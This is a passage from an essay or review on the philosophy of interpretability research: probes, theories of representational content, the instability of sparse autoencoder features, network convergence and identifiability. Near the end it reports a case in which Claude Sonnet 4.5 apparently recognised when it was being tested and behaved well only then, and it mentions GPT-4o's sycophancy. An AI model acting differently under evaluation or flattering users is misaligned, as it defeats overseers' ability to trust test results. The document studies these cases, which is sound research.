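These numbers are less reliable than they look. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on which model scored them, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in only 42% using the fixed prompt. Agreement on the strength of a claim's wording fell short of the threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected about one in six, mostly for where in the paper the claim appeared. The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode"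 counted the same as "encodes".

The meaning of "encodes" is a deeper problem. The scoring guide puts it on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts it on the bottom one. A paper that reports a probe and writes "the model encodes sentiment" would therefore have a gap of two by the guide and none by the checklist. Joshi and colleagues say that they measured how readers could interpret the words, and that the study doesn't show the findings to be unreliable. The study is good evidence that the field has no settled meaning for the verbs it uses most. Whether an author who writes "represents" has overclaimed depends on whether they meant it as a realist would.

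### What each side can claim

Suppose Othello-GPT is said to represent a certain disc as belonging to the player about to move. With only the probe as evidence, an instrumentalist can say that a linear reading of the activations identifies the disc's owner more than 99% of the time in games like those tested. This is enough to build a live display of the board, but the accuracy claim does not cover other kinds of games until someone tests them. A realist still has no evidence that the network uses the information the display shows.

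The edits let the instrumentalist also say that a particular vector changes the predicted moves as if the disc belonged to the other player. They help the realist more, because they show that the network's later computation responds to this direction in a way that fits the rules of Othello. The realist still lacks evidence that the network uses the same direction in this way when nobody is editing its activations. An edit can produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally, or activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Other parts of the network may also be able to play the same role, in which case this direction is one of several things that carry information about the board.

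If researchers rerun a single game with one vector changed, an instrumentalist can say what the network would have predicted in that game. A realist wants to say that the network predicted D3 *because* it represented the disc on D5 as its own and the disc on D4 as the opponent's. That claim requires a mapping from activations to squares and owners that gives the right answer across the whole range of possible edits, including combinations of them. It also requires a reason to think the edited direction is about the disc, when it could equally be about which moves are legal next, since the two nearly always change together in ordinary games.

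## What an internal state is about

A state can exist in a network and affect its output while people still disagree about its content. For instance, a direction that seems to track truth may instead track what is widely believed or usually written. Williams and colleagues describe a case in which the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann re-examined some probes for truth and found that the probes had often learned features that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not reliably in others.

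Cities make a simpler example because their locations are undisputed. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text. Linear probes could recover each place's coordinates from the models' activations. For places left out of the probes' training, their predictions formed a recognisable map.

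Reno, Nevada, is about a degree and a half west of Los Angeles, though many people would guess the opposite because Nevada is east of California. Suppose the direction for longitude in a model's activations puts Reno to the east. The model has misplaced the city if the direction represents longitude, but not if it represents where people think cities are. The model may also be correct if the direction represents which place names occur together in text, since writers often mention Reno alongside other places in Nevada. The activations are the same on all three readings. An account of what makes one reading correct is called a *theory of content*, and philosophers have developed several, mostly with animals and people in mind.

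### Information and causes

On informational accounts, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske set a strict standard: given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of the thing must be 1. Others require only that the state raise the probability. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the connection by mutual information,

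*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Suppose half the cities in a sample lie west of some line, and the longitude direction puts a city on the correct side 90% of the time, whichever side that is. Before looking at the activations, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the side. Afterwards about 0.47 bits remain, so the direction carries about 0.53 bits.

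Language models meet the informational condition, as Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from results like the map, but they meet it for too many contents at once. If the same direction matches popular opinion about the city 95% of the time, it also carries about 0.71 bits of information about popular opinion.

A good reason to reject the proposal that a state is about whatever it carries the most information about is that it would imply that people see patterns of light on their retinas and never the objects in front of them. The proposal would also rule out, whatever an experiment found, that a text-trained model's states are about cities rather than text. Cities affect such a model only through text, so by the data processing inequality its states cannot carry more information about the cities than about the text.

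Causal theories add that the thing represented must have helped to produce the state in the right way. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins but represents only the one who stood in front of the camera. Language models seem to do badly by this standard. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text is like an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to answer in place of one of them, but Bender and Koller argue that it cannot connect the word "coconut" to the thing because it has never come across one.

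Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causal chains can be long. Reno caused people to write about it, and their writing shaped the model. They also point out that a barometer represents a coming storm without the storm causing the reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds that people, too, are often linked to the things they talk about through other people's words; most people who can talk about Reno have never been there.

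Iwan Williams is more doubtful in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). He points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the appearance of a word is poor evidence that the thing is nearby. This matters less for locations, because writers can agree on where Reno is without being there. The bigger difficulty is that the causal chain from the city to the activations passes through what people believed and wrote. A causal theory that accepts long chains still has to explain why the content is the city rather than those beliefs or texts.

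### Relations that match

Structural accounts take maps as their model of representation. A set of internal states corresponds to a set of things if some way of pairing them preserves a pattern of relations. For example, Warsaw lies between Berlin and Minsk in longitude, so its activation should fall between theirs along the longitude direction. The relation between the internal states need not be spatial. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional colour space, and found a modest but statistically significant match, although the models had been trained only on text.

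Correspondences are very easy to find, so most structuralists also require the system to exploit them. Iwan Williams divides this requirement into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the inner relation. If neurons differed in colour, some ordering of their colours would match some ordering of things outside the brain, but nothing in the brain would respond to those colours. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between states in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

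Some evidence suggests that models' outputs are sensitive to their internal states. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model asked for the capital of Poland added a vector to its activations before producing "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other prompts, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" "Mogadishu", though the edit had no effect in 37% of cases. Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes for latitude and longitude on two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then shifted the activations for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country.

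Goldstein and Levinstein consider the structural condition met. They cite tests in which GPT-3 was given grids of numbers labelled with some compass directions and then labelled others correctly, even after the experimenters had rotated the grids. But they concede that structure alone does not determine what a state refers to. Newman raised much the same difficulty for structural realism. In this case, the state could refer to places or to the place names in text. Names of neighbouring cities tend to occur together, so the statistics of place names already form a rough map. The model may be relying on the state's match with those statistics, and the match with the Earth may be a side effect.

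Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. Researchers would adjust the geometry of a layer in two ways, once towards the real arrangement and once towards the arrangement in text, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance. This works only where the two arrangements differ. He suggests countries such as Australia, whose name may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Chen and colleagues varied only the match with real geography, so their result shows that the location direction matters, but not whether it represents real geography or the arrangement in text.

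Some philosophers avoid the question by holding that a state gets its content from its relations to other internal states. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this view, called *conceptual role semantics*, to language models. On this view, the state for "Reno" gets its content from its links to the states for "Nevada", "desert" and so on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the original theory also relies on non-linguistic representations of external properties, which language models lack. It grants that prediction alone may lead a model to build structures that track the world.

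### What training selected for

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, which is what the state was selected to do. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and the habit survived because those things were usually flies. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake, even though the pellet fits that description. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is the same kind of selection process, because weights that reduce the model's error persist and others do not. They see no reason why it should matter to the theory that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while evolution relies on random mutation.

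Their argument supports the claim that a model's states have functions, but it does not establish what those functions are. The dispute over whether the states are about text or the world is sharpest on this question. Iwan Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word. Williams thinks training history decides which task the model has. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, rewards predicting the word that comes next, whether or not the text is true. Later fine-tuning often rewards answers that human raters prefer. Since raters prefer accurate answers partly because they are accurate, he thinks fine-tuning can give a model the task of getting the facts right. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*,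 Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a text-trained model's vectors are ever about dogs or uranium, and they also treat this kind of fine-tuning as one way for a model to acquire a function that involves the world.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) challenges that answer on teleosemantic grounds. It concludes that states in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how words go together in text, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs. On this view, the longitude direction is at first about place names and later about where people think places are, but never about longitude itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters. The frog's ancestors starved if they missed the fly, but a model that misplaces Reno is not penalised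 if its rater makes the same mistake.

The challenge is a strong objection to any argument that infers "the states represent the world" directly from "training is selection". Its claim about pre-training is less secure, because a part can have a different function from the whole. A model might predict text by first working out where a city is and then working out what a particular writer would say about it. In Williams's example, a model continuing a passage by someone bad at geography might start from the correct answer and then move away from it. Training would have selected the first step because it was accurate about cities, even though the final goal was to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise suggest that models could represent the world as a means of predicting text.

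Adam Shai and colleagues found some evidence that prediction can produce such intermediate steps. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to reflect the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, in the geometric arrangement that theory predicts. This shows that learning to predict symbols can lead a network to track the process that produced them. But those probabilities can be calculated from the sequence alone, so they can still be interpreted as a summary of the symbols rather than a representation of the process.

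The claim about fine-tuning can be tested. If raters' beliefs shape the location direction, then fine-tuning with raters who all misplace Reno should strengthen the error, and fine-tuning with raters who look it up in an atlas should weaken it. Developers could also replace the raters with a program that checks answers against survey data. Selection would then depend on the city's measured position, and the objection about borrowed connections would be much weaker. People made the survey too, but it is hard to see why that should matter, since people's own knowledge of Reno usually comes from maps.

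### Three conditions and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that philosophers from several of these camps accept into experiments. Her experiments involve a system, a task (a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is) and a component whose activations might represent some property. The activations represent the property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if they could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. She regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

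A probe, with the usual controls, tests for information. To test for use, she applies an edit she calls *ablate*, which deletes the information about the property, much as amnesic probing does. If deleting information about longitude makes the model worse at identifying which of two cities is further west, the model was using that information.

Testing for misrepresentation requires an edit she calls *correct*. Researchers find an input that the model handles badly, change the activation so that later layers treat the input as having the property it really has, and see whether the output improves. One of her examples is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If changing that state from verb to noun makes the model accept the sentence, this supports the explanation. For Reno, researchers would move the city's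 activation west of the one for Los Angeles and ask the model again which city is further west.

Chen and colleagues came close to running this test. They pushed activations both away from the true coordinates and closer to them, and pushing them closer improved the answers only slightly. They suggest that the models were already doing nearly as well as they could. An average over all cities is a weak test of misrepresentation because most cities are already roughly in the right place. Correcting only the cities that the model gets wrong would be more informative.

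The result also depends on how researchers score the task. Harding lets them stipulate the task, while Iwan Williams thinks they have to find it in the training history. He objects that Chen and colleagues scored answers against real geography even though neither of their models was trained on human feedback. Moving Reno west makes a model more accurate about geography, but worse at predicting text if most writers share the common mistake about where Reno is.

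### Why a state must be able to be wrong

If a state represented whatever caused it, it would always be correct, and calling it a representation would add nothing to a list of its causes. The possibility of error distinguishes a state that is about longitude from one that merely correlates with it. Harding also has a practical reason for her condition, which is that people study models largely to explain their failures, and misrepresentation is one kind of failure.

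People who think the longitude direction is about text have to meet the same standard. They need to name a statistic in advance, such as how often two place names appear in the same paragraph, so that the state can misrepresent it. If they instead choose whatever statistic matches where the model places each city, the state can never be wrong.

Some accounts do not include error among the conditions for representation. Yetman requires that a state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal part in that behaviour. He deliberately says "robust" rather than "successful", because someone who reads a map of Toronto upside down will get lost in a consistent way, and it would be odd to conclude that they had no map. Whether an accurate state leads to success depends on how the system uses it, so he thinks neither representation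 nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the error condition, as redundant for its purpose of identifying beliefs.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, doubts that an internal state has a single correct content. On her deflationary view, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and which physical states carry out the computation. She accepts that those states are real. She treats everyday contents, such as "edge" in a theory of vision, as a *gloss*. Theorists add it to show how, in the system's normal environment, computing the function contributes to the ability they want to explain.

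For the location direction, the theory proper would include only vectors, weights and sums. "Longitude" would be the gloss, which is useful because it explains why those sums lead to correct answers about cities. If engineers reused the same weights for components on a circuit board with the same layout, the same computation would get a different gloss. Egan is therefore a realist about vehicles and close to an instrumentalist about content. On her view, a mapmaker can call the direction "longitude" and a psychologist studying common misconceptions can call it "where people think cities are" without either being mistaken about the network.

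Bielecka and Miłkowski argue against this general kind of anti-realism in *Representationalism and Rationality*. In their example, Alice wants to get to the university and waits for a bus that the company cancelled the day before. Waiting for it cannot get her there, so either she is irrational or she has misrepresented her situation. She is plainly not irrational, so she has misrepresented it.

Bielecka and Miłkowski expect the reply that this justifies attributing a false belief to Alice as a whole, but doesn't justify any claim about what is inside her. They answer that people and animals learn from their mistakes, often without noticing, and that this improvement must be explained by their internal models becoming more accurate. Simple feedback is not enough, because a system can adjust itself without being sensitive to what its states are about. They therefore look for systems that check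 an internal model against several sources and revise it when the sources disagree with it.

Pre-training looks more like simple feedback than the kind of learning Bielecka and Miłkowski have in mind, since it only adjusts the weights to improve the model's guesses at the next word. A better example would be a model that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Reno, finds that a map contradicts its plan, and starts again. This would be the right kind of learning if the model's longitude state for Reno moved west and its later answers about distances and neighbouring towns changed to match.

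Egan could accept every measurement in that experiment. She could say that the mechanism registered a mismatch between two of its own states, and that "it discovered that Reno is further west" is a gloss on this. Bielecka and Miłkowski are right that internal states alone cannot explain why a driver who followed the first plan would have gone the wrong way, since the explanation also has to mention where Reno is. But the purpose of the gloss is to connect the internal states to Reno's location. Their argument therefore works against people who want to drop content from explanations altogether, but has much less force against someone who keeps content and denies that it is a further part of the mechanism.

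### Which experiments depend on the account

Much of the research would be the same whatever the longitude direction is about. Researchers need the same probe controls and the same edits. Someone building a tool that steers a model's answers about places does not need a theory of content to test whether the steering works.

The accounts matter when someone claims that the direction is about cities rather than text or opinion. On an informational account, cities like Reno are the important test cases because the candidates differ only there. On a structural account, researchers would have to compare the two geometries that Iwan Williams describes. On a causal account, they would have to trace which documents shaped the state. If a model took a town's position from a novelist who made up the position, no causal chain leads back to the town, even if the novelist guessed correctly.

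Teleosemantics has the most awkward consequence, because it implies that two networks with identical weights could have states with different contents if one learned from raters and the other from survey data. No experiment on the finished networks could detect the difference, so anyone who downloads a model without its training records could not settle what its states are about. An instrumentalist will say that a difference that doesn't affect what the networks do is not worth looking for. A teleosemanticist can answer that the training history shows which outputs are errors, although a user who wants directions to Reno can already count them as wrong if they don't lead there.

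Popular misconceptions and true statements that hardly anyone believes can be used to test whether a truth probe tracks truth or common opinion. If the probe marks the misconceptions as true, it may still detect when a model departs from common opinion, but it will raise false alarms when the model correctly contradicts that opinion and will miss lies that most people would believe.

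## Whether a model has one true set of concepts

A truth probe is designed to detect a property its makers chose in advance. Many interpretability researchers have hoped for a full inventory of the concepts a network computes with, drawn from the network itself rather than from a human list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote researchers who wanted to enumerate every feature in a model, partly so they could check, for example, that it will never lie. Finding no feature for deception would be reassuring only if the inventory were complete.

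In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its features breaks down into smaller ones. Williams and colleagues call the belief that such a set exists the assumption of the One True Decomposition, and find it in phrases like "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints".

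Evidence that a model has features does not by itself show that it has one canonical set of them. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 post, Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent many features as directions in activation space, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features that way. He thinks the weak claim is well supported and the strong one speculative, and that finding more and more directions does little to confirm the strong one. A comment on the post says that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of such directions would count against the strong claim, but warns that people can always rescue the claim by making "feature" vaguer.

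### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Researchers have mostly looked for the canonical set with sparse autoencoders. The encoder turns an activation vector into a list of numbers, one for each candidate feature. Each feature is a direction, and together the features are called the *dictionary*. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up these directions, weighted by the numbers. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and lists with many nonzero numbers.

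The penalty for errors cannot single out one dictionary. Suppose a layer carries two quantities, *c*₁ and *c*₂, along perpendicular directions **e**₁ and **e**₂ of length 1. A second dictionary could use the directions halfway between them,

**u**₁ = (**e**₁ + **e**₂)/√2 and **u**₂ = (**e**₁ − **e**₂)/√2

with the numbers (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/√2 and (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/√2. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly. The sparsity penalty is supposed to break the tie. When only *c*₁ is present, the first dictionary uses one number, of size *c*₁, while the second uses two numbers whose sizes add up to about 1.41*c*₁. If the two quantities rarely occur together, training will prefer the first.

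The same penalty can favour the wrong dictionary when concepts do occur together. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six directions, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the nine-entry dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well and lowers the penalty for each coloured shape from 2λ to about 1.41λ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yet if the network computes colour and shape separately, the six-entry dictionary describes it better.

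### Training the same autoencoder twice

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, so researchers can test whether it always learns the same features by retraining it from different ones. Paulo and Belrose did this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using 32,768 features and the same text in the same order. They paired the features from the two runs to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space this large are almost always nearly perpendicular.

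Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features looked sensible. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. The most similar feature in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of what the model truly uses.

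The percentages depend a good deal on the method. Earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and an older autoencoder design, found that over 90% of features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. They used a different model and smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose, and matched features by their decoder directions alone, which probably explains part of the difference. With longer training, the unstable share fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can perform well without having reproducible features.

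The older design was much more stable in these tests too. With a similar number of active features, 81% of its features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer design. Stability by itself is also weak evidence of truth, since a biased method will give the same wrong answer every time. Paulo and Belrose learned, for instance, that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. Features in that collection that seem to persist from one layer to the next may match partly because of the shared seed.

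Gerasimov and colleagues also tested what the unstable features do by comparing the effects of removing each kind of feature from the reconstructions. They removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

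The individual unstable features varied between runs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. This region had fewer dimensions than the one occupied by the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in ordinary directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found roughly the same plane in each run but divided it into different features.

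Something similar may happen with real concepts. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle. One dictionary could cover the circle with directions near Monday and Thursday, and another could start from Tuesday and be just as accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability arises this way. Where it does, a realist has good grounds for saying that the network represents the cycle of days, but shouldn't conclude that it has a "Monday-ish" feature just because one dictionary includes such a feature.

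### Features that split and merge

A dictionary's features also depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. One small dictionary had a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Splitting alone doesn't rule out a canonical set, since the small dictionary might just be a coarser version of the large one.

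Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller dictionaries miss features by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary improves a smaller one's reconstructions, the smaller one lacked that information, and if it makes them worse, the smaller one already covered it. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it was incomplete as well as coarse.

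They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. So larger dictionaries also combine simple features into complex ones, as the sparsity penalty encourages, rather than only getting closer to a set of indivisible features.

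But this second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the Einstein feature is only partly a compound. Also, the fact that a vector can be broken into interpretable pieces does not show that the network builds it from those pieces.

Even very large dictionaries leave something out. When Leask and colleagues made their dictionary 128 times larger, from 768 features to 98,304, the reconstruction error fell only from 2.72 to 1.14. Most of the remaining error may be unimportant, since putting the largest dictionary's reconstructions back into GPT-2 preserved 98% of the layer's measured contribution to predicting the next word. But that figure is an average, so it would barely change if the dictionary missed a concept that matters in one conversation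 out of a million, and someone searching for deception may care about that conversation.

Williams and colleagues think splitting is a problem only for people who assume there is one correct level of detail. Biologists study organs, cells and ion channels without asking which is the real mechanism, because each level answers different questions. This reply works well for base64, where the small and large dictionaries can both be right. It is less convincing for random seeds. Two dictionaries that differ only in their seed describe the model at the same level, so a researcher's purposes give no reason to choose one over the other.

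### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually judge features by whether they make sense to people. Because there are tens of thousands of features to check, they have a language model label each one, then test whether the label predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies whose weight matrices they had replaced with random ones of the same mean and variance. To score each label, a language model read it with a passage in which some words were marked, and judged whether the marks fitted it.

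For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained network. In the smaller models, features from the trained network scored better. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores dropped almost to chance, which shows that the procedure doesn't give everything a good score.

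The structure probably comes from the text, as it did when a probe detected sentiment in a random copy of BERT. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words in every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if training had built more abstract categories.

Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than labels do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, few features were stable from run to run, although many still had high-scoring labels. A feature that reappears across seeds and is absent from the random copies is therefore a much better candidate for something the network learned than a feature that only has a good label.

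### Evidence that networks converge

Comparisons of whole networks have found more agreement than comparisons of dictionaries. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become larger and train on more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave. On this view, pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, so networks trained on either should come to represent those objects in similar ways.

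Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model and the ten other captions with the most similar activations in the language model. They then counted how many of those ten pictures had their captions among the ten captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The best scores were around 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects large differences. They also conceded that some information does not carry over between images and text, since no description fully conveys what a total solar eclipse looks like.

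Later tests have had mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the vectors that different models assign to texts, without giving it any text encoded by both models. This would be impossible if the models' arrangements of texts had nothing in common. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić report that some standard measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks' representations don't really correspond. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though the networks still placed the same items close together.

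Even if the convergence is real, it doesn't follow that the networks share a list of concepts. A measure based on nearest neighbours depends only on distances between activations, and rotating all the activations together leaves those distances unchanged. Two networks could place the days of the week on identical circles and get a perfect score, but the score wouldn't show which directions in the circle are features. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the instability of dictionaries, and it supports structural realism better than it supports belief in a canonical set of concepts.

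Large models learn from much of the same internet data, so even their structural agreement may reflect the shared data more than the world the data describe. Evidence that models share features would have to come from matching the features themselves, and Junxuan Wang and colleagues have reported some matches between language models with different architectures.

### What the evidence can fix

Statisticians have a precise way to describe how much of an answer the evidence settles. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available evidence fixes it uniquely, or fixes it up to a stated class of equivalents. In the case of features, the usual goal is identifiability up to permutation and rescaling. If **c** is the list of true concepts and **z** is the list that a method recovers, this means

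**z** = **PDc**

where **D** multiplies each entry by a nonzero constant and **P** changes the order. Suppose the true concepts are sentiment and topic. A method that returns topic first and sentiment second, with sentiment doubled, has found them in every sense that matters. A method that returns sentiment plus topic and sentiment minus topic has not, although someone could work out both concepts from its answers after being told how it mixed them.

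Joshi and colleagues point out that a low training loss doesn't rule out mixed concepts, because several sparse dictionaries can achieve nearly the same loss. Ruling them out takes further assumptions or more varied data. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. It provably recovers these concepts, up to order and scale, if they change in sufficiently varied combinations and the method's other assumptions hold. If every pair that differs in topic also differs in sentiment, the method cannot separate the two.

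Not every use requires the strictest form of identifiability. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two groups linearly separable. Steering may need the right block of dimensions but not the right axes within it, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual elements. For example, the runs roughly agree on the region shared by the unstable features in GPT-2, so someone could use any of the dictionaries to erase everything in that region, but could not assume the same for editing one concept inside it.

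Joshi and colleagues interpret this in the spirit of structural realism. They propose treating the recovered factors as coordinates, rather than assuming, as people in their field often do, that there is a true set of underlying factors. They call that assumption "platonic", in a sense unrelated to Huh's hypothesis. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points with different numbers, and neither set of numbers is the true one. On this reading, researchers discover a class of equivalent descriptions of a network and the relations that all of them preserve.

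Which descriptions count as equivalent also depends on what researchers can do to the network. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two descriptions of a network may be equivalent under every edit tried so far but not under a new one.

The example also helps the realist, because the filing was magnetised before the magnet arrived. Similarly, if a new kind of edit shows that later layers respond to only one direction in a plane, it is natural to say that they did so all along. This makes the structuralist reading harder to defend as a view about what networks contain, because it implies that a network gains structure whenever someone invents a tool to detect it. The reading still works as a rule about what researchers should assert, since they should not claim distinctions they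 have no way to detect.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for a complete account of a network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team now picks problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, concrete tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

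The Google DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. Through much of 2024 the team had judged autoencoders by how well they traded sparsity against reconstruction error, but it came to think that nobody knew what a given error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe restricted to a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models unlearn things. They did help people find things they were not looking for, such as a model's representations of which people and places it can recall facts about. The team therefore lowered the priority of this research but did not declare it useless.

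In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team there subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did not outperform it.

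Defenders of a deeper approach think this is giving up too early. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written a few months before the DeepMind post, Potts (2025) argues that causal theories have always proved useful in science and engineering. He adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. He admits that he has no example of interpretability succeeding in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not analyse its internal mechanisms. If Potts had to judge a model's risk today, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working.

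One comment on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that nobody could have predicted what the most important breakthroughs would be good for, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. This is true of Newton, but it doesn't help researchers choose among current projects, because most projects whose uses nobody can predict don't lead to breakthroughs like his.

| | Pragmatic interpretability | Full reverse engineering | Identifiability research |
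|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A specific problem, such as stopping a model from acting differently under test | A complete account of how the network computes its outputs | A class of descriptions that the evidence cannot tell apart |
| Measure of success | Results on a proxy task, compared with simple methods | Explanations that leave little of the network's computation out | Proof or evidence that rival descriptions outside the class fail |
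| Stopping rule | Explore for about two weeks, then move on if no proxy task can validate the findings | None that the field has agreed on | Stop when the remaining class is narrow enough for the task |

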